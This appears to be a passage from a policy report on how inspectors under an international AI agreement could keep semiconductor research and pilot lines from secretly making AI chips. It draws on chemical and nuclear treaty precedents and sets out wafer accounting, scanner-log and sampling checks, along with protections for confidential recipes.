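| ITRI and UMC | Opened October 1977 | April 1982 | 4.5 | New factory on empty land |
| ITRI and TSMC | Six-inch plant built in the 1980s | From 1987 | Little or no gap | New company in an existing building |
| Dresden | First one-megabit chip shown September 1988 | Never achieved | – | Official publicity for the chip |
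| Rapidus | Started April 2025 | Planned by March 2028, AI chips later | About 3, then 4 or more for AI chips | New fab on Hokkaido |

The number of tools has to grow most. Rapidus needs 20 or more scanners for its first production target, and many more etching and deposition machines. Few existing research buildings could hold them all, so a state that wanted thousands of wafers a month would have to construct a new building, and satellite images would show the foundations. Deliveries of large machines would follow for months.

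Staff numbers also grow, but some sites start with far more people than others. ITRI trained about 40 people for its demonstration plant, and transferred 500 to 600 with the six-inch plant a decade later. An increase of that size would attract attention in a small town, but at Albany, where about 3,000 people already work, it might pass for a new research programme. The types of jobs being filled would be a better clue, because production needs operators and maintenance technicians on every shift, while a laboratory mostly hires researchers.

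Electricity use is a better sign of a new building than of a switch to production in an old one. Cleanrooms use a lot of power to move, filter and cool air, whether or not they are processing wafers. An institute that added a second cleanroom would need a larger power supply and perhaps a new substation, but if it switched from experiments to product wafers on the same tools, its electricity use might barely change. Gas and chemical use follows the number of process steps more closely, but a line already busy with short-loop wafers might not use much more of those either.

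Two of these projects announced their growth because they wanted customers and investors. Even Dresden, which hid where its tools came from, showed off the chip those tools helped make. The three cases show that growing to commercial size took years and left evidence in the form of buildings, machines and people, but they don't show how well a state could have hidden a new factory if it had tried.

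A programme that needed only 1,000 or 10,000 processors could do without most of that growth, so the TSMC case is the most relevant one for inspectors. They would look for an existing line that had been given the same tool models as a working fab and engineers who had run that fab's process, and whose recipe no longer changed. ITRI did the first two in 19 months with the help of a willing supplier.

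## How nuclear and chemical treaties limit laboratories and pilot plants

An agreement on AI chips would have to state how much a research line may make and what its owner must report. Treaties already set such rules for laboratories that handle nerve agents and institutes that study uranium enrichment, and they let the research continue. The chemical rules mainly limit quantities, while the nuclear rules require states to account for their nuclear material and to describe some research that uses none.

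### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with the fewest peaceful uses, such as sarin, mustard gas and ricin. Medical laboratories still use tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, in diagnostic tests, and defence scientists need real agents to test gas masks and antidotes.

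Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets states make Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The annex also limits where a state can make them.

| Place of production | Most it can make in a year | Permitted purposes | Declared and inspected |
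|---|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility | 1 tonne, the ceiling for the whole country | All four | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg | Protective | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes, above 100 g |
| Laboratories | Less than 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

The single small-scale facility is the only place where a state can make these chemicals in any bulk, and the annex limits its equipment as well as its output. No reaction vessel can hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres can hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. A plant that refilled small vessels often enough might still exceed its allowance, so the state must also report each year how much of each chemical the facility made, used and stored, which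 ingredients went in, and what the chemicals were for. It also forecasts the next year's production.

Inspectors receive an equipment list and detailed diagrams at least 180 days before a new facility starts work. They check the vessels on their first visit and can install monitoring instruments. At the 10 kg facilities, they must also confirm that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

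A laboratory cannot escape these rules by calling its work research, because a legitimate purpose is only the first condition for making the chemicals. Whether inspectors come depends mainly on the quantity, which they can measure, unlike intention. Purpose still matters for small quantities, because the 100 g exemption does not cover protective work, probably because studying how an agent gets through a gas mask is close to what a weapons programme would do.

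A state that spread its production over exempt laboratories would need more than 10,000 of them to make a tonne in a year. A laboratory exempt from inspection could not supply an army, but a hundred grams of nerve agent could still kill people.

The convention also uses a minimum capacity to define a factory. According to the treaty text published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site that can make less than a tonne of the chemicals concerned is not a chemical weapons production facility. The American export rules on chips set no such minimum.

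### What the Additional Protocol added

Nuclear safeguards are stricter about small amounts. South Korea's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that makes a bomb possible, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A laboratory with a few grams has far less than that, but the state generally still has to report them. The state can ask for an exemption, for instance for gram amounts inside measuring instruments.

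Agreements like South Korea's focused on material that states had declared. Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, although the weapons programmes behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Iraq came close enough to a weapon to alarm governments, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol that states could add to their agreements.

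The Protocol requires states to describe research related to the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain that this is because engineers can develop a uranium enrichment centrifuge to an advanced level before putting any uranium in it. A state must give the location and a general description of each project, including its aims and progress, and update this information every year.

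The guidelines exempt basic science, but a state should declare research that, if successful, would have a direct application in developing one of the listed nuclear processes, such as enrichment or reprocessing. The state should therefore declare a study of reaction rates for a reprocessing method, but need not declare similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope.

Governments disagreed about how much research states should have to declare. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to exempt all research that did not involve nuclear material, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). Germany and Japan objected that a government often does not know what private laboratories are doing and may have no legal power to find out. Under the compromise, a state must fully declare research that it funds, authorises or controls. For private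 research, it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only on enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of waste treatment. Mexico warned that the phrase "every reasonable effort" could create loopholes.

Inspectors also gained wider access, including short-notice inspections and the right to collect environmental samples (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The samples are usually dust wiped from surfaces, in which a laboratory can find particles of uranium or plutonium and measure their isotopes.

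### South Korea's laser experiments

In early 2000 scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state institute in Daejeon, enriched uranium without reporting it. They vaporised the metal and used lasers tuned to a colour that uranium-235 absorbs and uranium-238 does not. The light charges the uranium-235 atoms, so an electric field can pull them out of the vapour. From 3.5 kg of natural uranium they made about 200 mg of enriched material. Its average enrichment was 10.2 per cent and the highest 77 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

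The institute had an ordinary reason to own the equipment. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the equipment was built to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. A specialist quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* said that anyone who could enrich ytterbium with such lasers could also enrich uranium, since only the frequency differs. About 14 scientists took part in the work. South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised it and that the government did not know.

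The inspectors were suspicious well before they had proof, and they asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. South Korea refused both times. The Additional Protocol took effect in South Korea on 19 February 2004. In March inspectors visited the centre but could not take samples, and officials still said the laser programme had used no nuclear material. South Korea admitted the experiments on 23 August, when it submitted its first declaration under the Protocol, and said the government had learned of them in June.

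By then more than four years had passed, and the scientists had dismantled the enrichment equipment. Inspectors could still sample the product and calculate whether the declared set-up could have produced it, and both checks roughly agreed with South Korea's account. They had less success tracing the origin of the uranium. The institute had also made about 154 kg of unreported uranium metal in the 1980s, but the IAEA could not confirm the amount because the institute had dismantled the laboratories involved in 1994.

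A separate plutonium experiment shows that sampling can find evidence of undeclared work 15 years later, though the state may take years more to explain it. In 1997 inspectors found two tiny particles containing plutonium in a shielded chamber beside a research reactor in Seoul. Nothing South Korea had declared could explain them, and the country did not acknowledge any plutonium work when the agency raised the matter in 1999. More samples confirmed the finding in 2003. In March 2004, more than six years after inspectors found the particles, South Korea admitted an experiment from 1982.

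Inspectors did not catch the laser work in the same way. South Korea's older agreement already required it to report the uranium, but the Protocol also forced the government to describe the institute's research in writing, knowing that inspectors could soon take samples there. The timing suggests that this led the government to disclose the experiments, though the agency's earlier questions about the laser centre probably helped.

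The IAEA's director general called the failure to report "a matter of serious concern", and the agency's board agreed. The board's conclusion, published that November (IAEA, 2004), also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and cited the case as evidence that the Protocol was useful. The 200 mg contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, so a significant quantity would be more than a million times larger. The concern was about what the scientists had learned to do and the state's failure to report their work.

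### Biopreparat and a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and other biotechnology. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and many of its institutes secretly developed weapons.

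Western governments had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They learned the scale of the civilian network, Biopreparat, only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, described a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that was meant to make anthrax in bulk only if war came. An idle plant like this would not have broken a limit on yearly output, so inspectors would have needed to examine its capacity too.

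### A limit on wafers

An agreement on AI chips could copy the chemical rules by exempting cleanrooms that finish only a few wafers a year, inspecting larger research lines, and setting a national ceiling. This would suit most universities, whose cleanrooms could realistically make very few AI processors.

A national ceiling would matter more for chips than it does for chemicals. If a hundred laboratories each make just under 100 g of a nerve agent, together they produce about 1 per cent of what the country may legally hold. A hundred cleanrooms that each finished ten wafers with a mature 5 nm process would have about 28,000 defect-free dies the size of an H100 processor. Few universities could come close to running such a process, but a state might register a more capable institute as several small ones.

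The chemical model has a more basic problem when applied to pilot lines, because research can use far more wafers than a violation would require. A chemist may need a few grams of a nerve agent and an army needs tonnes, so diplomats could set limits between those amounts. Albany can start more than 10,000 full-flow wafers a year for research, while 1,000 AI processors would need only 36 wafers from a mature process or 930 from a poor one, so a limit low enough to prevent that violation would end most of the research.

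A wafer is also a poor unit of measurement because its computing power depends on the node and the yield, whereas a gram of sarin is the same in any laboratory. The table applies the report's earlier assumptions to 100 wafers of 300 mm, using dies of 814 mm² for the two older processes and 500 mm² for the newest. It counts transistors, which makes the older processes look more capable than they are.

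| Process | H100s matched in transistor count, at 0.1 defects per cm² | At 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 55 nm | 85 | 3 |
| 5 nm | 2,800 | 110 |
| 2 nm | 6,700 | 910 |

A single limit for every line would therefore be far too strict for Zhejiang's 55 nm process or far too loose for a successful 2 nm one. The chemical treaty offers a partial solution, because its limits depend on how dangerous a chemical is. For the less dangerous lists, inspections start at between 10 kg and 200 tonnes a year, according to *Thresholds*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chip agreement could likewise set lower limits for newer nodes. It would be hard to adjust those limits for yield, because yield changes from month to month and the laboratory knows it much better than the inspectors do. The agreement would therefore have to assume a good yield everywhere.

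Limiting AI processors might work better than limiting wafers. The chemical treaty takes a similar approach, restricting particular chemicals but not a laboratory's other chemistry. Under such a limit, a pilot line could process any number of test wafers, but only a handful a year with rows of large processor dies. Inspectors would have to tell the two kinds of wafer apart, which is harder than enforcing a limit on all wafers.

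Such a limit would have to cover stocks as well as yearly output, because chips can work for years, while laboratories use up chemicals in experiments and many agents decay. An institute that kept 200 processors a year would have 1,000 after five years. States would also need to revise the numbers regularly as AI developers learn to train models with fewer chips. When governments added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, OPCW (2020), the chemical treaty's inspectorate, confirmed that the existing reporting rules applied to them. A chip agreement could likewise keep its limits in an annex that states can update without renegotiating the treaty.

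### Tools and traces

Inspectors can easily check the 100-litre limit on reaction vessels by measuring them, but chipmaking has no equivalent small vessel. Chemists can buy glassware of almost any size, while lithography scanners are built only for high volumes. On the figures assumed for Albany, one scanner could handle 35,000 wafers a year and one etching chamber about 6,300. Limiting a laboratory to one tool of each kind would reduce its output, but not to a safe level.

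Uranium is also easier to monitor than wafers because it is controlled from an early stage, a bomb needs a known minimum amount, and its isotopes show whether someone has enriched it. Chipmakers use millions of nearly identical blank wafers a month, so a few hundred would be hard to notice in trade figures. Swipe samples from a cleanroom bench would not reveal whether the line had made AI processors or phone chips, because both involve the same materials. Inspectors would depend on masks, machine records and scrapped dies, which a laboratory can destroy more thoroughly than it can remove dust from a shielded chamber.

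Chips are easier to verify in one respect, because a few of them do little harm. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit in their draft treaty. An agreement can therefore ignore a professor who makes a dozen processors for an experiment. A state that wanted thousands would also need memory, packaging and a data centre, and inspectors could discover the programme at any of those stages.

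### Declaring chip research

A limit on output would not restrict a laboratory that developed a process for a secret fab. The Additional Protocol is the better model for such work. Applied to chips, its exemption for basic research would exclude much university work, such as measuring how electrons move through a new material. Covering only process development relevant to AI chips would exclude very little of the rest, because a 5 nm process developed for phones can also make AI processors. Most advanced pilot lines would therefore have to declare their projects, even if nobody there had designed an AI chip.

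The distinction between public and private research would cause more trouble for chips than it does in the nuclear field, because companies do much of the world's chip research, including at shared sites. The publicly funded NanoIC line at imec would clearly fall under the stricter duty, but a project that one chipmaker paid for in the same cleanroom might not. An agreement would probably have to require full declarations from companies as well, so governments would need new laws to obtain the information. The declarations could stay general, as the nuclear ones do, and give a project's location, aim and stage without its recipe.

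It would also need to state when a result is important enough to report at once. South Korea's 200 mg was useless for a bomb, but it showed that the institute could enrich uranium. Similarly, a research line's first working AI processor would add nothing to a country's computing power, but it would show that the line has a usable process, a suitable design and a set of masks, and could start making more the next day.

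Baker reports no known major failure of nuclear safeguards where states have accepted the Additional Protocol. But only a few attempts at serious violations are known, and a successful one might have gone undetected. He points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. States could likewise start by declaring their advanced research lines and the main tools on them, then set limits on output after inspectors had seen what those lines normally do.

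## How inspectors could tell research from production

Inspectors can check a state's claim that a line is for research by looking at how much its work repeats, since they cannot see what the wafers are for. Researchers start small lots that differ from one another, stop many of them after a few steps, and change the recipe when they see the results. A production team runs one design on one recipe for months, needs duplicates of the slower tools, and sends its finished wafers on to testing and packaging.

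Inspectors could therefore ask how many wafers a line has finished with the same masks and recipe in the past three months. A team comparing two versions of an etching step may need a few dozen wafers, while a state that wanted 1,000 H100-sized processors from the poor process assumed for Albany would need 930. Engineers who study yield also run the same masks and recipe repeatedly, so inspectors would have to learn what was normal for each line before setting a limit. They would also want other evidence.

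Inspectors could use nine kinds of record to tell research from production. The ratings in the last column are judgements, because no treaty has yet applied these checks to a research line.

| Indicator | Who holds the record | Innocent explanations | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers bought and started | Wafer supplier, facility | Breakage, stockpiling, reused test wafers | Low on its own |
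| Photoresist and gases | Chemical suppliers, facility | Expired stock, tool cleaning, new recipes | Low |
| Mask sets | Mask maker, facility | Prototype for a customer | High for finding a product, low for quantity |
| Scanner logs | Facility, perhaps ASML | Repeated test chips in a yield study | High if nobody can edit them |
| Tool inventory | Toolmakers, facility | Spare tools, tools reserved for partners | High for capacity, low for use |
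| Power and water | Utility companies | Weather, repairs, a new cleanroom | Low |
| Staff and shifts | Facility, tax authorities | Research that already runs day and night | Low, but interviews help |
| Scrap | Facility, waste and recycling firms | Fewer destructive tests | High if inspectors control the scrap |
| Outgoing dies | Facility, packaging company | Samples for partners | High at the packager, low at the gate |

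### Wafers and chemicals

A line that switches from experiments to production may buy fewer wafers, as the Albany figures showed, so wafer purchases alone can mislead inspectors. The amount of photoresist used per wafer is more informative. Suppose a full-flow wafer needs 60 coats of resist and an average short-loop wafer needs 15, which matches Albany's four-to-one ratio of capacities. A line that processes 5,000 full-flow and 20,000 short-loop wafers a year applies 600,000 coats, or 24 per wafer. If it switched entirely to production, it would apply the same 600,000 coats to only 10,000 wafers, or 60 per wafer. Inspectors could notice that change from suppliers' sales records without entering the building.

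Inspectors would probably miss a partial change. If the line replaced 2,000 short-loop wafers with 500 secret full-flow ones, the average number of resist coats per wafer would rise from 24 to 25.5. A new research programme could easily change the average by more. Resist also expires, and laboratories throw some of it away. At 2 millilitres a coat, the 500 full-flow wafers would use 60 litres, or 5 per cent of the line's annual consumption.

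Gas consumption is an even weaker guide, because tools use gases to clean their chambers as well as to process wafers, and a team that keeps changing recipes cleans more often.

### Masks and scanner logs

A short-loop experiment may need only one or two masks, while a complete processor needs a matching set of dozens. The mask maker knows how many layers the customer ordered and roughly which node they suit. Inspectors could ask the laboratory which declared programme a full set belongs to. The order would not show how many chips the laboratory had made, because one set can print thousands of wafers. A laboratory that writes its own masks leaves no record with an outside company.

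Inspectors could use scanner logs to see how heavily each mask was used. Each chip layer requires a particular mask, and the scanner's software can record which mask was used, when, and for how many exposures. An H100-sized die nearly fills the 26 by 33 mm area that a standard scanner exposes at once, so each die needs its own exposure. A run of 500 wafers with 63 whole dies each would need at least 31,500 exposures from every mask in the set. If inspectors sorted the log by mask, such a run would stand out from experiments that used a mask on a few dozen wafers.

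The most likely innocent explanation is a yield study on a memory test chip. Inspectors could check this by looking at one of the wafers. They would also need to check the laboratory's log for tampering. If someone deleted a run, the log's total would be lower than any count ASML had collected from the same scanner. A false mask name wouldn't change the total, so inspectors would also need to compare the log with the masks in storage.

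### Equipment, utilities and people

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a plant's floor area or number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on its output. That bound would be very loose at a research line. On the figures assumed for Albany, one scanner could handle 35,000 wafers a year, enough for almost a million defect-free H100-sized dies if the process were mature.

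Duplicates of the slower tools are a better sign of production. A production team wants several etching tools of the same model, adjusted to give the same result, while a researcher may be content with one. Inspectors can check serial numbers against the toolmakers' sales, so an inventory of imported machines is hard to falsify. But a laboratory may own a second tool only in case the first breaks down, and an inventory cannot show which wafers each tool processed.

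Inspectors could get power and water figures from utility companies, which keep their own meter readings. It would be hard to detect a small diversion from these figures. If half of a site's electricity is used to keep the cleanroom running regardless of tool activity, 5 per cent more processing would raise total consumption by 2.5 per cent, and a warm summer could have the same effect. Water use has a similar problem, because both the cooling systems and the tools that rinse wafers need water.

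Night shifts don't prove that a line is in production, since Albany's research line also runs around the clock. Interviews could help more, because every experimental lot should have an engineer who ordered it and wanted the result. An inspector could pick a lot at random and ask that engineer what she changed, what she measured and what she did next. To disguise a production lot, someone would have to invent an experiment and plausible data.

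Questions of this kind have exposed false accounts before. According to Baker, Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. He also notes that states have sometimes refused to answer, which suggests that a credible cover story is hard to invent.

### Scrap and finished dies

Most research wafers end up as scrap, often because engineers cut them to look at the layers. If a line starts as many full-flow wafers as before but scraps far fewer, somebody may be keeping the finished wafers. A dishonest laboratory could also report wafers as scrap and keep them, so inspectors need to see the scrap itself.

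Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken or defective AI chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has arranged to certify its destruction. The same rule could apply to wafers. A laboratory would put its scrap wafers in a sealed container, and inspectors would count them before a contractor took them away. Recycling complicates the count because firms strip and polish test wafers for reuse, so one wafer can enter the line twice. Manufacturers usually mark each 300 mm wafer with an identification number, so inspectors could follow individual wafers instead of relying on totals.

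Chipmakers already have commercial reasons to keep such records. *Silicon Provenance*, from the industry trade association SEMI, recommends tracing each device back to its raw wafer so that companies can verify its authenticity and investigate faults. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, a manager at the software company PDF Solutions describes collecting the identities of individual devices and connecting factories to a traceability system. A research line with many users may keep less orderly records than a fab, so an agreement would have to set a minimum standard.

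Finished dies are the most direct evidence of production, but also the easiest to carry. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, and the 540 or so flawless H100-sized dies from 500 wafers made with the poor process would weigh about 800 grams in total. American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of a missile plant because a missile is too large to hide, but guards at a laboratory would have to search every bag for dies.

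Inspectors would do better to look for the dies at packaging companies. These companies count what they receive, and 540 processors with five memory stacks each would need 2,700 stacks. This check fails if the laboratory does its own packaging and the state has its own supply of memory.

### What researchers have proposed

Existing proposals include many of these checks, usually for fabs. Baker suggests installing instruments on chipmaking machines, or on their power supplies, to measure how much a declared fab produces. Inspectors would also examine the fab's purchases of materials and monitor what enters and leaves the site. To find undeclared machines inside a declared fab, they would compare the building with its plans and look for secret rooms. To find undeclared fabs, he proposes using satellites and other intelligence methods, suppliers' sales records, and short-notice inspections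 of suspicious sites.

The same equipment would work on a pilot line, because it counts wafers whatever their purpose. But Baker's routine checks would include a pilot line only if someone had classed it as a fab.

Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors measure the quantity and type of chips at semiconductor manufacturing facilities. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips partway through production, and they could stay on site permanently if the agreement allowed it. Wasil and colleagues intend the sampling to confirm that the chips contain any control features the agreement requires, but it would also suit research lines, because inspectors can tell from a half-finished wafer whether it carries one large design or many small tests. They also propose remote sensing, including infrared images, to detect undeclared chip manufacturing, but that would help little at a known research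 building.

Scher and Thiergart propose a register of production facilities in the key parts of the supply chain, with documents for every transfer of components between firms. Their fab inspections would combine cameras, employee interviews and stock audits, and would verify each plant's claimed capacity. As with Baker's scheme, these measures would cover a pilot line only if it counted as a production facility. Their proposal to track experts would apply however a site was classified, so it is one of the few measures that could detect a research institute developing a process for somebody else.

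*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests checking that fabs make no more than a fixed number of chips, or that they make only authorised designs. A limit on numbers could apply to a laboratory, but a list of authorised designs would be impractical there because researchers may print a new test design every week. The paper also proposes restricting access to silicon wafers and critical machines. A restriction on sales would cover any buyer, including a university.

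The draft by Scher and colleagues could cover pilot lines from the start, but it also ends monitoring of a production facility once the state has repurposed it under the technical body's oversight. A fab that became a research centre might then keep most of its tools without being inspected. The annex that defines production facilities could prevent this by keeping a site under monitoring for as long as it has the tools.

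Fab inspections are less common in the literature than these examples suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six include chip production tracking, but only three include fab inspections and two include production caps.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate question of how a buyer could know that nobody had tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. A verifier counting chips could use some of the same records, but a chip that passes these checks may still be undeclared.

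### A 10,000-wafer line that diverts 5 per cent

Suppose a state declares a research line that processes 10,000 full-flow wafers a year, all 300 mm wafers on a 5 nm process, and secretly uses 500 of them for AI processors. Under the assumptions used for Albany, it would gain the following numbers of H100-sized dies a year.

| Process | Flawless dies | Usable dies, allowing two faulty units |
|---|---|---|
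| Mature, 0.1 defects per cm² | 14,000 | 25,000 |
| Poor, 0.5 defects per cm² | 540 | 4,700 |

In about three weeks, even 540 processors could reach the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. With a mature process, the number of diverted chips would exceed 10,000, the low end of the range Baker assumes for a serious violation.

Inspectors could look for the 500 wafers with a balance like the one that the IAEA uses for nuclear material:

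unaccounted wafers = opening stock + wafers received − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − closing stock

At an honest laboratory with perfect records, the result would be zero. Real records contain mistakes, such as a broken wafer that nobody wrote down, so the result will vary around zero. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest balances, they should investigate whenever the result exceeds 1.64 standard errors.

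| Standard error of the yearly balance | Alarm above | Chance of detecting 500 missing wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (100 wafers) | 164 | Over 99 per cent |
| 2 per cent (200 wafers) | 329 | 80 per cent |
| 3 per cent (300 wafers) | 493 | 51 per cent |
| 5 per cent (500 wafers) | 822 | 26 per cent |

The error rates are illustrative, but a careful laboratory could probably do better than 2 per cent, because wafers are separate, numbered objects and much easier to count than uranium dissolved in a chemical plant's pipes. Smaller diversions would still be hard to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which is mainly about how states use AI chips, warns that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

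A state could exploit this by using several laboratories. If ten lines of this size each diverted 1 per cent, and each balance had a standard error of 2 per cent, the chance of an alarm at each line would be about 13 per cent, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The state would gain 1,000 wafers in total. If inspectors added the ten balances together, the standard error of the total would be only about 630 wafers, assuming the errors were independent. They would then have a 47 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, at the same false-alarm rate. An agreement should therefore require a national balance as well as one for each laboratory.

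A more serious weakness of the balance is that it detects only missing wafers. If the laboratory recorded the 500 wafers as failed experiments and handed over 500 other wafers as scrap, or if it declared them as prototypes and kept them in storage, the numbers would still agree. Inspectors would have to examine what was on the wafers.

Random sampling makes this manageable. If each wafer spends three months on the line, about 2,500 are there at any time, in 100 pods of 25. With a steady diversion of 5 per cent, five pods would contain AI processors. Inspectors who opened 20 pods at random would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. Four such visits a year, with 80 pods opened in total, would raise that chance to 99 per cent.

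This calculation assumes that inspectors could recognise the wafers and that nobody moved pods after the inspectors arrived. If the state processed all 500 wafers together, they would fill 20 of the 100 pods, and a single visit would almost certainly find them, but only during those three months. Inspectors should therefore come at unpredictable times, with gaps shorter than a wafer's time on the line. They should also receive a list of every pod's position as soon as they enter.

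False alarms would be routine. If an agreement covered 40 research lines and inspectors balanced each line's accounts every quarter, eight of the 160 checks a year (5 percent) would make an honest line look suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. A verifier could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive measures at one site, call for a temporary pause, and eventually impose partial penalties. At a research line, the first step might be to recount the scrap.

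The early steps need to be routine. Baker reports that the IAEA has long had the right to make special inspections but rarely uses it, because governments expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first. He also finds that inspectors seldom discovered secret nuclear sites by themselves. The IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries, and in three of them it started mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the agency had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. The first sign of a diversion at a research line might likewise be a tip, which the wafer accounts would then help inspectors test.

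### Protecting recipes and state secrets

A laboratory has good reasons to resist these checks. A scanner log can contain exposure settings and the order of the layers, which a competitor could use to copy a process. At a shared line like imec's, the log would expose the work of competing companies. Harack and colleagues describe a general conflict between transparency and security, in which a state believes the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less safe.

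For many checks, inspectors need only a small part of the information in a laboratory's log. The laboratory could replace the name of every mask, recipe and customer with a code that stayed the same over time. Inspectors would see that somebody had used one set of masks on 500 wafers, but not whose masks they were or what they printed. They could then ask about only that set. Inspectors could still see how busy each programme was, which some companies would dislike.

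A computer that both sides trusted could reveal even less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking AI models with such machines, which would take in large amounts of confidential data but output only a short result. At a laboratory, the machine could read the complete scanner log and report only whether any mask set had exceeded an agreed number of wafers. Both sides would first have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the hardware or the program, which may be harder than the calculation.

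Sealed logs would let a laboratory keep its records on site. Each day, its computer would calculate a short code called a hash from the complete log and send it to the inspectors. Inspectors could not reconstruct the log from the hash, but changing even one entry would produce a different hash. If they later had grounds to read one week's records, they could recalculate the hashes and check whether anyone had altered the log since. SEMI recommends the same kind of check to protect manufacturing records from substitution and tampering. A hash cannot show whether the original entries were true, so inspectors would still need to compare the logs with wafers, masks and scrap.

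Inspectors could also limit what they saw on the wafers. The gaps where a saw will separate the dies form a grid. A simple instrument could measure the grid's spacing and report only whether the dies were larger than an agreed size, without recording any circuits. A processor made from several smaller dies would pass this test, so inspectors would also need the mask counts.

Companies care as much about who inspects them as about which instruments the inspectors use. A Chinese toolmaker might not want American engineers near its prototypes, and an American chipmaker would object to Chinese engineers for the same reason. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral third-party authorities that could verify manufacturing without giving one company's data to another. Wasil and colleagues would give inspectors enough access to check for a violation but too little to learn the details of permitted work.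 Their example concerns AI training, but an inspector who only opens pods and reads codes would have much the same role.

Classified lines are harder to inspect because a state may refuse to let any foreigner examine a wafer or a log. Inspectors could instead count the wafers going in and weigh all the scrap, which the state would first grind to powder. The difference would be the most silicon the state could have kept. This would limit the number of chips without revealing anything about them. With a mature 5 nm process, 20 wafers would carry about 560 flawless H100-sized dies, so any secret allowance at an advanced line would have to be below 20 wafers.

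This approach works only if the classified work needs few wafers. Harack and colleagues' best practices for verification include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. For chipmaking, that would mean keeping classified programmes off the most advanced lines where possible, or giving them separate tools in a small area that inspectors could watch from outside.
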